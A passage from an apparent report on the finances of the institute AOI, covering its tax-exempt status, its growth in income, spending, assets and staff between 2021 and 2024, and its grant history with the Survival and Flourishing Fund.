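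However, Cause IQ's profile of AOI, which has no updates after December 2023, already described it as a 501(c)(3) organisation that could receive tax-deductible donations. The 2024 ruling may have replaced an earlier one, or the profile may have been wrong.

Tax data from Cause IQ, Impala and Siviq show how much the institute grew:

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $436,501 | $1.8m |
| Spending | $85,689 | $1.1m |
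| Total assets | $350,812 | $1.6m |
| Employees | 2 | 7 |

In 2021 the institute spent most of its money on pay for Eckersley and Gallagher. In 2024 it took in about $724,000 more than it spent. After debts it had around $1.5m left, enough for about 16 months at that year's rate of spending.

AOI may have needed those savings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists no grant to AOI, perhaps because the institute didn't apply. AOI was also missing from the fund's second round of 2023, but it received its largest grant the following year.
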